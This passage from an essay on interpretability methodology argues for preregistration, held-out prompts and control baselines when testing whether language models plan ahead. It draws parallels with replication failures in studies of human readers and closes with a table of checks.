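More prompts reduce sampling error, but they can't fix a measurement that doesn't match the claim. A million stories would give a very precise estimate of how well a probe predicts the animal without showing that the model uses what the probe finds. Deciding in advance what result would count as lookahead helps researchers choose a measurement that matches the claim, and it limits how many analyses they can try. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends preregistering such decisions, as psychologists did after their own failed replications.

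Preregistration is harder to enforce with models than with people. A researcher can run an entire experiment on an open model in an afternoon and register the plan the next day, whereas the nine laboratories could not have secretly tested hundreds of readers before registering theirs. Registering the plan before the model's release would prevent this, as would having another group write the test prompts after registration.

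Researchers also have good reason not to preregister everything. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, had not expected to find the "rabbit" features at the newline, and a study limited to a registered test of the end of the line could have missed them. Researchers know too little about how models work to list the interesting possibilities in advance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does not apply its statistical requirements to work meant to generate hypotheses.

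An exploratory search and a preregistered test work well together. Fleur and colleagues found a pattern in one group of readers, preregistered it and tested it on another group. The same procedure is much easier with a model, so researchers have little excuse for stopping after the search. *Readable, Faithful, Used* recommends using a second model to check the locations a search finds. Testing them on new prompts in the same model seems a better first step, because a failure in a second model could mean only that the two models work differently.

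### Checks for the next experiment

| Problem in studies of readers | Equivalent in studies of models | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging responses into ten bins, which hides differences between sentences | Pooling many samples from a few prompts into one success rate | Report the rate for each prompt, and bootstrap the prompts instead of the samples |
| Choosing the time window or electrodes after seeing the results | Choosing the layer, position or intervention strength that works best | Choose them on one set of prompts and test once on another, or correct for every combination tried |
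| Not testing for an effect before the article appears | Not testing a system that can't contain the model's plan | Train the same probe on word counts and on untrained networks |
| Not checking for the known effect at the noun | Reporting a failed intervention without showing that the method works | Use the same method where it should succeed, such as on the last word of a couplet's first line |
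| Treating a non-significant effect as zero | Concluding from a failed probe or patch that a model doesn't plan | Report the largest effect the data allow, with the number of prompts as the sample size |
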